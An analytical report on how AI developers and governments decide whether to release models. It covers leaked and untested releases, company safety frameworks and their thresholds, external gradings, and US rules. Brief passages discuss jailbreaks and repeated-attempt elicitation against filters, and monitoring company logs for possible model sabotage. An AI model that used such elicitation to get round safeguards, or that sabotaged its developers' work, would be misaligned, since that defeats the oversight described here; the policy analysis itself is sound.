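Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. About a week later, someone posted the weights as a torrent, a way of sharing files directly between users' computers, and anyone could download them. Meta responded that some people had tried to circumvent its approval process, but that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness.

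Even careful vetting is less likely to prevent a leak as the number of recipients grows. If each approved researcher has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one of 100 recipients does so is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. With 3,000 recipients, it is 95%. A developer that wants to share weights with thousands of people should therefore ask whether it would accept publishing them, because a leak is likely.

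Microsoft lost control of a model in April 2024, when a team at Microsoft Research Asia published the weights of WizardLM-2, which it described as one of the most powerful open models, and deleted them a few hours later. The team had missed the toxicity test, which checks for abusive or otherwise harmful output. Microsoft's policy required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to an employee in a news report excerpted by Slashdot. The team apologised on Twitter, explaining that it had not released a model for months and was "unfamiliar with the new release process", Android Authority reported.

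Several people had downloaded the model before Microsoft deleted the files, and copies were soon all over the internet, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The team had released two versions under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to its release post on Hugging Face. That licence is irrevocable and lets anyone redistribute a work, so Microsoft had no legal way to recall those versions.

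Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 soon after releasing it, but OctoAI, which hosted models for customers, had put it online almost as quickly. OctoAI ran its own toxicity tests after it had begun offering the model, and it had a commercial interest in a good result.

The damage was probably limited, because anyone who wanted a capable open model could already get one. The version OctoAI hosted was a further-trained copy of Mixtral-8x22B, which the French company Mistral AI had already published.

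WizardLM-2 fits the route of leaks and misconfiguration only loosely, because the researchers meant to publish the model but forgot to test it first. They were able to publish it untested because uploading it did not require approval. If reviewers had been the only people with the password to Microsoft's public account, the team would have found out about the missed test before the launch.

### Nine days to test GPT-4o

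OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024, according to sources cited by Fortune (2024). Employees told the Washington Post that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date in advance and the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, answered that OpenAI "didn’t cut corners" on safety. Another representative admitted the company had compressed the review, according to TechYes' *Openai safety concerns agi*.

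Both statements from OpenAI could be true, since its staff may have completed every test on the list by working long hours. But a serious flaw found on the eighth day would often have required more training and another round of tests, which do not fit into one day. The reviewers could have blocked the launch only by persuading the company's leaders to abandon a date the leaders had chosen.

Testers also find fewer flaws in less time. Suppose that every serious flaw has the same chance of turning up on each day of testing, and that testers would find 90% of the flaws in 30 days. The share they miss after t days is then 0.1^(t/30). After nine days it is 0.1^0.3, or about 50%. Extra testers can make up for some of the lost time, but not where the result of one test determines what to try next. The findings from those nine days also applied to the version OpenAI launched, not to later updates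 such as the one it withdrew in April 2025.

GPT-4o is the clearest example from these years of a launch planned before the review. OpenAI could have avoided the problem without testing for longer if it had announced the date only after it had the results.

### How the gates failed

| Case | What happened at the gate | Route to deployment by default | Could the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
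| Bing test in India | Microsoft went ahead without the DSB | Silent change | Yes |
| GPT-4 enhancements | The DSB approved one, and the directors heard that it had approved three | Silent change, if OpenAI shipped the others | Yes |
| ChatGPT | Executives decided, and the directors had no gate | Unexamined uses of a general model | Yes |
| LLaMA | Meta vetted the recipients but could not control their copies | Leak | No |
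| WizardLM-2 | The team forgot a required test | Closest to misconfiguration | No |
| GPT-4o | Staff did the review with the launch date already set | Launch plan fixed before the review | Yes |

GPT-4o was reviewed, so a stricter rule about who must approve a launch would have done little. Its reviewers needed time and the power to move the date. WizardLM-2 and the Bing test both broke existing policy, so a technical lock that opens only with the board's approval would have been more useful than another policy. A lock would have helped with ChatGPT only if someone had first decided that a free chatbot needed the directors' attention.

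### How much weight the cases can bear

Most of these accounts come from people or companies with a stake in them. Toner and McCauley voted to fire Altman, Kokotajlo was campaigning for AI workers' right to speak out, Musk's lawyers were trying to win his case, and the companies had reputations to protect. The most reliable evidence is therefore what a company conceded against its own interest: Microsoft's confirmation of the Indian test, the WizardLM team's apology, and the admission that OpenAI had compressed the review of GPT-4o. The claim about the three enhancements depends mostly on Toner's account.

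The cases also don't show how often review worked, because smooth reviews don't make news and a model stopped in review has no users to complain about it. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the DSB had reviewed several frontier models. The public learned only through a lawsuit years later that Murati had sent a model through the board.

Publicly known cases can greatly overstate how often companies skip review. Suppose that outsiders hear about half of all skipped reviews but only 2% of those done properly. If they know of five skipped reviews and one proper one, companies appear to skip review 83% of the time. The best estimate of the true numbers, however, is ten skipped and 50 proper, or 17% skipped. Nobody outside the companies knows the real reporting rates, so outsiders can't tell from these six cases whether executives routinely ignored a review board or nearly always obeyed it.

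A review might not have changed any of the outcomes. WizardLM-2 might have passed its toxicity test. According to Microsoft, experts carried out numerous rounds of adversarial testing before the public preview of Bing's chatbot, and other testers looked for problems in ordinary use. Users still encountered Sydney within days. Microsoft then limited the number of exchanges in a session, among other measures, because the chatbot tended to drift in long conversations. If someone with authority over the launch had read the complaint of November 2022, it might have alerted Microsoft to the problem sooner than a DSB meeting would have.

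## Capability thresholds and named sign-off in company frameworks, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, AI companies began to publish rules for their deployment decisions. The rules describe abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice produce a biological weapon, and state what the company must do before it deploys a model with such an ability. OpenAI had no such criterion when it released GPT-2. The rules are voluntary, and each company writes, interprets and amends its own. Anthropic, which published the first set, promised to stop if it could not make a model safe enough. In February 2026 it withdrew that promise, arguing that the world might be less safe if it alone stopped.

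### If-then commitments

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the approach under the name "responsible scaling policy". Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy's principle as an if-then commitment: if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, the company must introduce a stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what protection much stronger models would need. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

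A company that sets the condition early decides before it has a finished model, a launch date and customers waiting. Anthropic also hoped that its staff would treat safeguards as launch requirements and that competitors would copy the policy. It expected to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade governments to act.

Thresholds are useful only if the company notices a model approaching them, and a model can gain abilities between tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy therefore included a buffer. The company would test again whenever effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and it aimed to set its warning level so that a model would need six times more effective compute to become dangerous. A model just below the warning level could then grow fourfold before its next test and still not be dangerous. This works only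 if developers can predict ability from compute, and Anthropic found that it could not make confident predictions with its methods. It dropped the sixfold requirement in October 2024.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. The signatories included Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company chooses its own thresholds and judges its own models, so a company can keep this promise by setting its thresholds very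 high.

### One decision under OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) describes a decision step by step. Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at biology and wants to offer it to the public.

The framework applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally. It also covers some agents that only OpenAI's staff use, and updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. A Safety Advisory Group made up of OpenAI leaders settles doubtful cases.

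OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In the first category, a model is High if it gives meaningful help to people with basic technical training who want to create a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

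OpenAI compares the biological help its models give with the help available from 2021 tools. Because this baseline is fixed, small gains from one model to the next add up. With GPT-2, OpenAI had compared each version only with the one before.

Staff then run automated tests. For each test, they set in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because an attacker may find a way around refusals. The results go to the advisory group in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a test by outside experts. It weighs all the evidence, so a test score above the preset level is not decisive on its own. In this example, the group finds that the model has reached the High threshold.

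OpenAI's staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. For each one, they explain which safeguards apply and how well they work, and estimate the remaining risk. They might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests even under attack, that monitoring would catch a malicious user in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access.

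The advisory group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose something else. For example, it might find that the filters are too easy to evade and recommend releasing the model only to vetted laboratories.

The chief executive or a designee can accept that advice or release the model to everyone. Either way, that person makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can also decide without the group, since the group has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board may reverse the decision.

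This procedure has most of the elements of an admission decision, including a trigger, evidence and an identifiable decision-maker, but its criterion is vague. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI gives no figure for how much risk may remain, so two conscientious executives could read the same report and decide differently.

The board can reverse a launch, but OpenAI does not need the committee's approval beforehand, and directors cannot reverse a launch that nobody has told them about, as happened with ChatGPT. The framework requires OpenAI to document the advisory group's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. If the chief executive overruled the group, there would therefore be an internal record, but OpenAI does not promise to publish the disagreement.

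Giving the group a veto might lead it to refuse too much. OpenAI could leave the final say with the chief executive but make it harder to overrule the group, by requiring the chief executive to send the board written reasons before the launch.

### Test results as a lower bound

OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Under this framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk.

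OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. One way is to make repeated attempts, a technique developers call best-of-N. If a model solves a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but a user who tries 20 times and can recognise a correct answer will succeed with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Anthropic (2026) admits in its policy changelog that some of its tests before October 2024 left out best-of-N, though it thought it unlikely that they had badly underestimated the model.

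OpenAI also uses some tests to conclude that a model has not reached a threshold, which is hard to reconcile with calling the results a lower bound. A low score rules out an ability only if the testers tried about as hard as a capable attacker would, so OpenAI needs evidence about the testers' effort as well as the score. It adds a safety margin to allow for some of this uncertainty. In some cases it has treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it could not rule that out.

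When OpenAI accepts the residual risk, it writes down why, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. For the biology model, OpenAI might write that the risk is acceptable because only 200 vetted laboratories have access and no known attack defeats the filters. That justification would no longer hold if OpenAI opened the model to the public or if somebody published an attack that worked. OpenAI could assign an employee to watch for each event. The approval can therefore lapse under certain conditions, as drug approvals have been able to since 1962, although OpenAI itself decides whether those conditions have occurred.

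### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide what to do about Claude Opus 4, which might have crossed the threshold for ASL-3. That safety level was meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic ran a trial in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with Opus 4 as well. According to the model's system card, the internet-only group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. The difference was too large to ignore, but the trial did not establish that a novice could carry out the better plan.

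On 22 May Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, as it had for every earlier model, but it had not determined that the model had done so. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, which are separate AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous content. Its plans from October 2024 also included slower and more thorough monitoring of conversations, a procedure for fixing newly discovered jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), and a rule that nobody could access the model's weights without a colleague's approval.

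Eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. Version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on 14 May, no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who sets out to steal the weights. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause that than a theft. The argument is reasonable, and Anthropic published the change, but amending a requirement a week before having to meet it gives outsiders reason to wonder whether the deadline prompted the argument.

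The decision to activate the safeguards is easier to defend, because a light precaution can be justified even when the danger is uncertain. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, L the harm it would then cause without safeguards, and c the burden of the safeguards. If the safeguards work, they are worthwhile when p is greater than c/L. If c is 1 and L is 1,000, any probability above 0.1% is enough. Anthropic found the burden of ASL-3 reasonable, so it did not need to know whether Opus 4 had reached the capability threshold.

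The same reasoning gives a different answer when the precaution is to stop developing models. If stopping means a loss of 200 instead of 1, p has to exceed 20%. It is then no longer enough for a company to say that it cannot rule out the danger. It needs to estimate roughly how likely the danger is, and Anthropic found that its tests could not provide that estimate.

Anthropic calls this problem the "zone of ambiguity". Its models began passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

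In September 2026, sixteen months after Opus 4, Anthropic was still judging its models' capabilities under uncertainty. It concluded that its newest model could help a person with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the second conclusion "with some uncertainty". Anthropic released the generally available version, Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

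### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version, 3.4, as current on 2 December 2026.

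| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are inadequate | Anthropic does not train or deploy the model | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations, and may choose to in others |
| Safeguards for stronger models | Sets of required safeguards (ASLs) | A strong argument that the risk is contained, with no fixed list |
| Main risk document | Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report on all covered models every three to six months |
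| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case relies heavily on comparison with other developers |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of outsiders that can appoint some of Anthropic's directors.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the industry. For example, it recommends that a developer whose AI can automate research make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard on its own.

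Anthropic's promises to delay depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it does at least as well as they do. In the most likely case, which falls between these two, several companies are close in capability and at least one is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, but says it would strongly consider doing so.

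Anthropic's Risk Reports assess all of its models together rather than a single release. They must explain why the benefits justify the risks and review past decisions to use a model internally. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues in eight numbered claims that its models will not sabotage its work, and it states the argument's limitations, so a critic can see which claim to attack.

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report before each launch. A report covers models up to a date that can be 30 days before publication, and the next report may follow six months later. A model released the day after the first cut-off could therefore wait about seven months to be covered. Anthropic partly closes this gap by publishing a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges to be significantly more capable, and it still issues system cards.

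Outside review has similar limits. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only when a report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated research and also omits information readers need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers. This is an improvement because executives can no longer choose a friendly reviewer on their own.

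Anthropic has replaced some of its old requirements with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published set of goals that it calls ambitious but achievable and grades itself on. One goal was to find jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was useful because it was specific enough for Anthropic to fail publicly, though failing would only have embarrassed the company and would not have stopped a launch.

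### Whether one company should stop alone

Anthropic's main argument for rewriting its policy is that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest standards without help. It cites a RAND report which found that protecting weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need assistance from national security agencies. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped when it wrote the first policy.

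This argument depends on how much more dangerous the other developers would become if one stopped. Suppose, hypothetically, that five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. If one developer stops and nothing else changes, it falls to 7.8%. For stopping to do no good, the risk from each of the other four would have to rise by about a quarter, from 2% to 2.5%. That could happen if they hurried to take the absent company's customers, or if they had been relying on its safety research. But it is far from obvious that it would, and the public versions of Anthropic's argument include no estimate of the increase.

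Any of the five developers can also argue that its own exit would leave the field to less careful rivals, and most developers believe they are more careful than their rivals. If all five reason this way, none will stop, even if all would prefer that everyone stop. Sam Altman used similar reasoning in 2022, when he proposed releasing an open model before a competitor could.

An unconditional promise may also influence rivals and governments, because it shows them that a company is willing to lose money over a risk. That is stronger evidence of danger than a warning from a company that carries on. Anthropic relied on this effect in 2023, and it credits the old policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt their own frameworks. Anthropic says the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise without ever having had to keep it.

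Anthropic's best reply is that a promise it expects to break is worth little. It could have kept the old wording and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it says it rejected that option because doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Outsiders now know that Anthropic might proceed with a model it considers risky, and they would have been worse informed if it had quietly weakened the definitions.

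OpenAI had made a similar allowance in April 2025. It may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. At Anthropic, the board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report if comparison with competitors is a major reason for going ahead. Each company has a check that the other lacks. OpenAI's public notice lets outsiders object, and Anthropic's requirement for approval by people who don't run the company makes it harder for executives to exaggerate how reckless their rivals are.

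### A threshold met by forecast

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. The threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, and the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration.

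Anthropic defines doubling the pace of progress as making two years' normal progress in one. If training compute and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, and at double the pace it grows 81-fold. Doubling the pace is much harder than doubling each researcher's output, because researchers also need computers and time for experiments.

METR had examined the evidence up to July with access to a private version of Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from Anthropic's own figures. Most of the relevant researchers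 at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If an estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3, there would be about a 46% chance that the true figure was 2 or more. A rule that takes effect at exactly 2 therefore leaves the company to decide whether the threshold has been reached, and it will decide under commercial pressure.

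METR (2026) also tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR was not paid for this work, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it did not think Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's research as a whole.

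Counting forecasts makes sense because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its website.

Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and search them for sabotage, and get more outside review. It does not by itself require a halt. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic's policy, however, leaves such a pause to its discretion unless one of the competitive situations applies.

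OpenAI promises to halt, but only at a much higher speed. Its Critical threshold for self-improvement is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. If the baseline is ninefold annual growth, as in Anthropic's example, a year at five times that pace would mean growth of 9^5, or about 59,000-fold. A company moving that fast might pass the point where it wanted to stop before it had finished measuring. Anthropic's threshold would be reached earlier but has weaker consequences. OpenAI could add a similar early threshold and still keep its promise to halt.

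### Who decides at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires staff to write a safety case when a model reaches one of its "critical capability levels", and a corporate governance body must find the case adequate before general release. The February 2025 version gives examples of such bodies, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. This gives reviewers more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group has, but the framework doesn't make clear which person would answer for a bad approval.

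Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, gives the decision to a leadership team, which can approve a release, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. Meta would stop developing a model it found to pose a critical risk and withhold one that posed a high risk. But the standard for a critical risk is hard to meet because the model has to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so two companies with equally dangerous models can each argue that their own is not unique.

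xAI put more emphasis on numbers in its framework of August 2025. It would deploy a model if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on topics such as biological weapons, and lied less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. It also assigned "risk owners" to particular dangers. A numerical rule is easy to check, and an executive can't reinterpret it the night before a launch. It can still be a bad rule. A model that answers 1 in 25 restricted questions passes, but an attacker who rephrases the question 50 times, with the same chance on each attempt, would get an answer with a probability of 1 − 0.96^50, or 87%.

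### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, scores the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%.

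The companies scored badly on the rules that would stop a project. Almost none gave a number for the risk it would tolerate or specified the level of capability at which it would pause development. Without such limits, a chief executive who approves a risky model has not clearly broken any rule. The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026, which moved further from a fixed stopping point but added regular reports on overall risk.

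The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks a panel of independent experts to grade AI companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 used 35 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, and drew on public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, received a D or D−. No company scored above a D on "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that surpasses human abilities.

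Even the leading companies score poorly in both gradings, though the two are not fully independent, since published safety frameworks count toward the score in each. A company can raise its score by hiring someone to write a better document, or lose points by not writing down a careful practice. The 35% score also doesn't measure how safe a company is, because a framework that scored well on 64 criteria but let the chief executive ignore all of them would still get a high mark.

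Companies can also depart from their written procedures. A grader who read only the rules of the joint Deployment Safety Board would not have learned that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India.

Anthropic is a milder example. When it reviewed its first year under its 2023 policy, it found four departures from the text. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed some test tasks without updating the policy, left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and run tests in one area that were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged the danger minimal in every case. The late tests probably did no harm, but leaving out the techniques could have hidden a dangerous ability. Anthropic responded partly by tracking such gaps and partly by loosening the policy, extending the interval between tests from three months to six. Readers know about these departures only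 because Anthropic published them, so a company that never admits any may look more compliant.

Evidence about conduct would have to come from inside the companies. The most useful evidence would be a list of the models that reviewers objected to and what executives did next. Roughly once a year, Anthropic has promised to commission a review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review will not cover whether its decisions were right. An auditor could confirm that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer signed every Risk Report without learning whether either had ever refused to sign one.

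## Standards and laws that require a decision before release or use, 2023 to 2026

AI companies can change their own deployment rules, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Between 2023 and 2026, standards bodies and governments also issued rules that the organisations subject to them could not change. Some of these rules recommend a decision before launch, others require one, and a few prohibit launch until an official approves it.

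The rules impose three kinds of duty. A duty to decide and document requires an organisation to weigh the evidence before going ahead and to record who accepted the risk. A duty to publish requires it to tell outsiders what it tested and found. A duty to obtain permission requires it to wait until someone with authority over the project approves it. A law that imposes one duty does not automatically achieve the purpose of another, because a company can publish a long report on a launch that nobody seriously considered refusing, or decide carefully without telling outsiders.

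### Two voluntary standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. NIST expects an organisation to know enough for an initial go/no-go decision once it has worked out what a system is for and whom it might affect, and to decide again after measuring the risks. In *Manage*, part of a companion playbook, NIST calls on the organisation to determine whether the system achieves its purpose and whether its "development or deployment should proceed". The organisation should weigh the risks against the benefits, and NIST notes that AI may not be the right solution to the problem. The framework also recommends consulting a broad set of interested parties before deployment.

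NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance and doesn't specify a level of risk at which a system must not be deployed. The framework is voluntary, so an organisation doesn't break the law by deploying a system without first deciding whether it should. NIST is now updating the framework.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is also voluntary, but an organisation can hire an auditor to certify that it complies. Managers must approve the plan for treating AI risks and accept whatever risk remains. The standard's list of controls includes documenting a deployment plan and checking that the system meets its requirements before deployment. A company that skips these steps may lose its certificate, which matters if customers demand one. The certificate applies to the company's management system and does not show that any particular model is safe.

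### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

In April 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, required federal agencies other than the intelligence agencies to follow a similar procedure. Its memorandum M-25-21 applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and detecting benefit fraud.

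Suppose an agency wants to buy software that flags fraudulent benefit claims. Its staff must first test the software in a way that reflects the results they expect in real use. If the vendor won't share the model, they can test it by submitting sample claims and examining the answers. They then write an impact assessment covering the expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs and a schedule for reassessment. An employee who took no part in developing the system reviews the assessment and notes any gaps. Those comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk.

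An agency that does not follow these practices for a high-impact use must safely discontinue that use. The default is therefore to hold a use unless someone approves it, whether the system is new or already running.

This is close to a full admission decision, with evidence, an internal reviewer and a signature, but OMB does not specify a risk that the official must refuse. The reviewer can object in writing but has no veto. OMB also encourages agencies to have the risk accepted by officials who are accountable for the programme's success. These officials know the programme well and will have to deal with any failure, but they may also have requested the software.

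An agency can lawfully skip some or all of the procedure. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. OMB sets no maximum number of people or months, so an agency could call a fairly large deployment a pilot. The officer can also waive individual requirements after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year, and cannot delegate the power to grant it. The agency normally has to publish a summary.

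Reclassification is easier. For a use on OMB's list, an official can document that the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision. Human oversight alone is not enough to justify this, since OMB states that a use can be high-impact with or without it. But if a caseworker reads every claim that the software flags and agrees with it 98 times out of 100, the agency can argue that her judgment is the basis for the decision, while a claimant's lawyer can argue that she is mostly confirming the software's output.

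Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to make their high-impact AI systems comply or stop using them. When FedScoop contacted 28 agencies, some had complied, some had reclassified uses, others still had work to finish and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. FedScoop listed the Labor Department, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs among the compliant agencies. Any agency still using a non-compliant system after the deadline should have switched it off, unless it had a waiver or the use was an exempt pilot. The reclassified uses are harder to judge, because some agencies may have been overcautious when they first labelled a system high-impact, while others may have relabelled it to avoid the work. Outsiders should be able to tell which from the published summaries, provided that these explain how staff use the output.

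### Autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense requires permission for some weapons before it develops them and again before it puts them into service. Its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

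| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations of the weapon, its training and its procedures confirm this |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including against an enemy's countermeasures | The tests have assessed the weapon under those conditions |
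| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards and monitoring are in place, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The directive's flowchart ends with "Do not develop or field the system" if the officials do not approve, so a weapon does not go ahead if they make no decision. The early review also makes it easier for officials to refuse, because before development they are cancelling a design. By the time of fielding, the military may have spent years and billions of dollars on the weapon, and units may be waiting for it.

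The directive exempts weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. It also exempts supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles, and systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. It does not cover autonomous cyber weapons. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

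The exemptions may cover most of what the Pentagon builds. The directive first appeared in November 2012, and in March 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The department was no more forthcoming about reviews under the 2023 version. Perhaps nobody had wanted to build a weapon that needed approval. Engineers may also have kept a human operator in their designs to avoid the review, in which case the directive influenced weapons that the three officials never reviewed.

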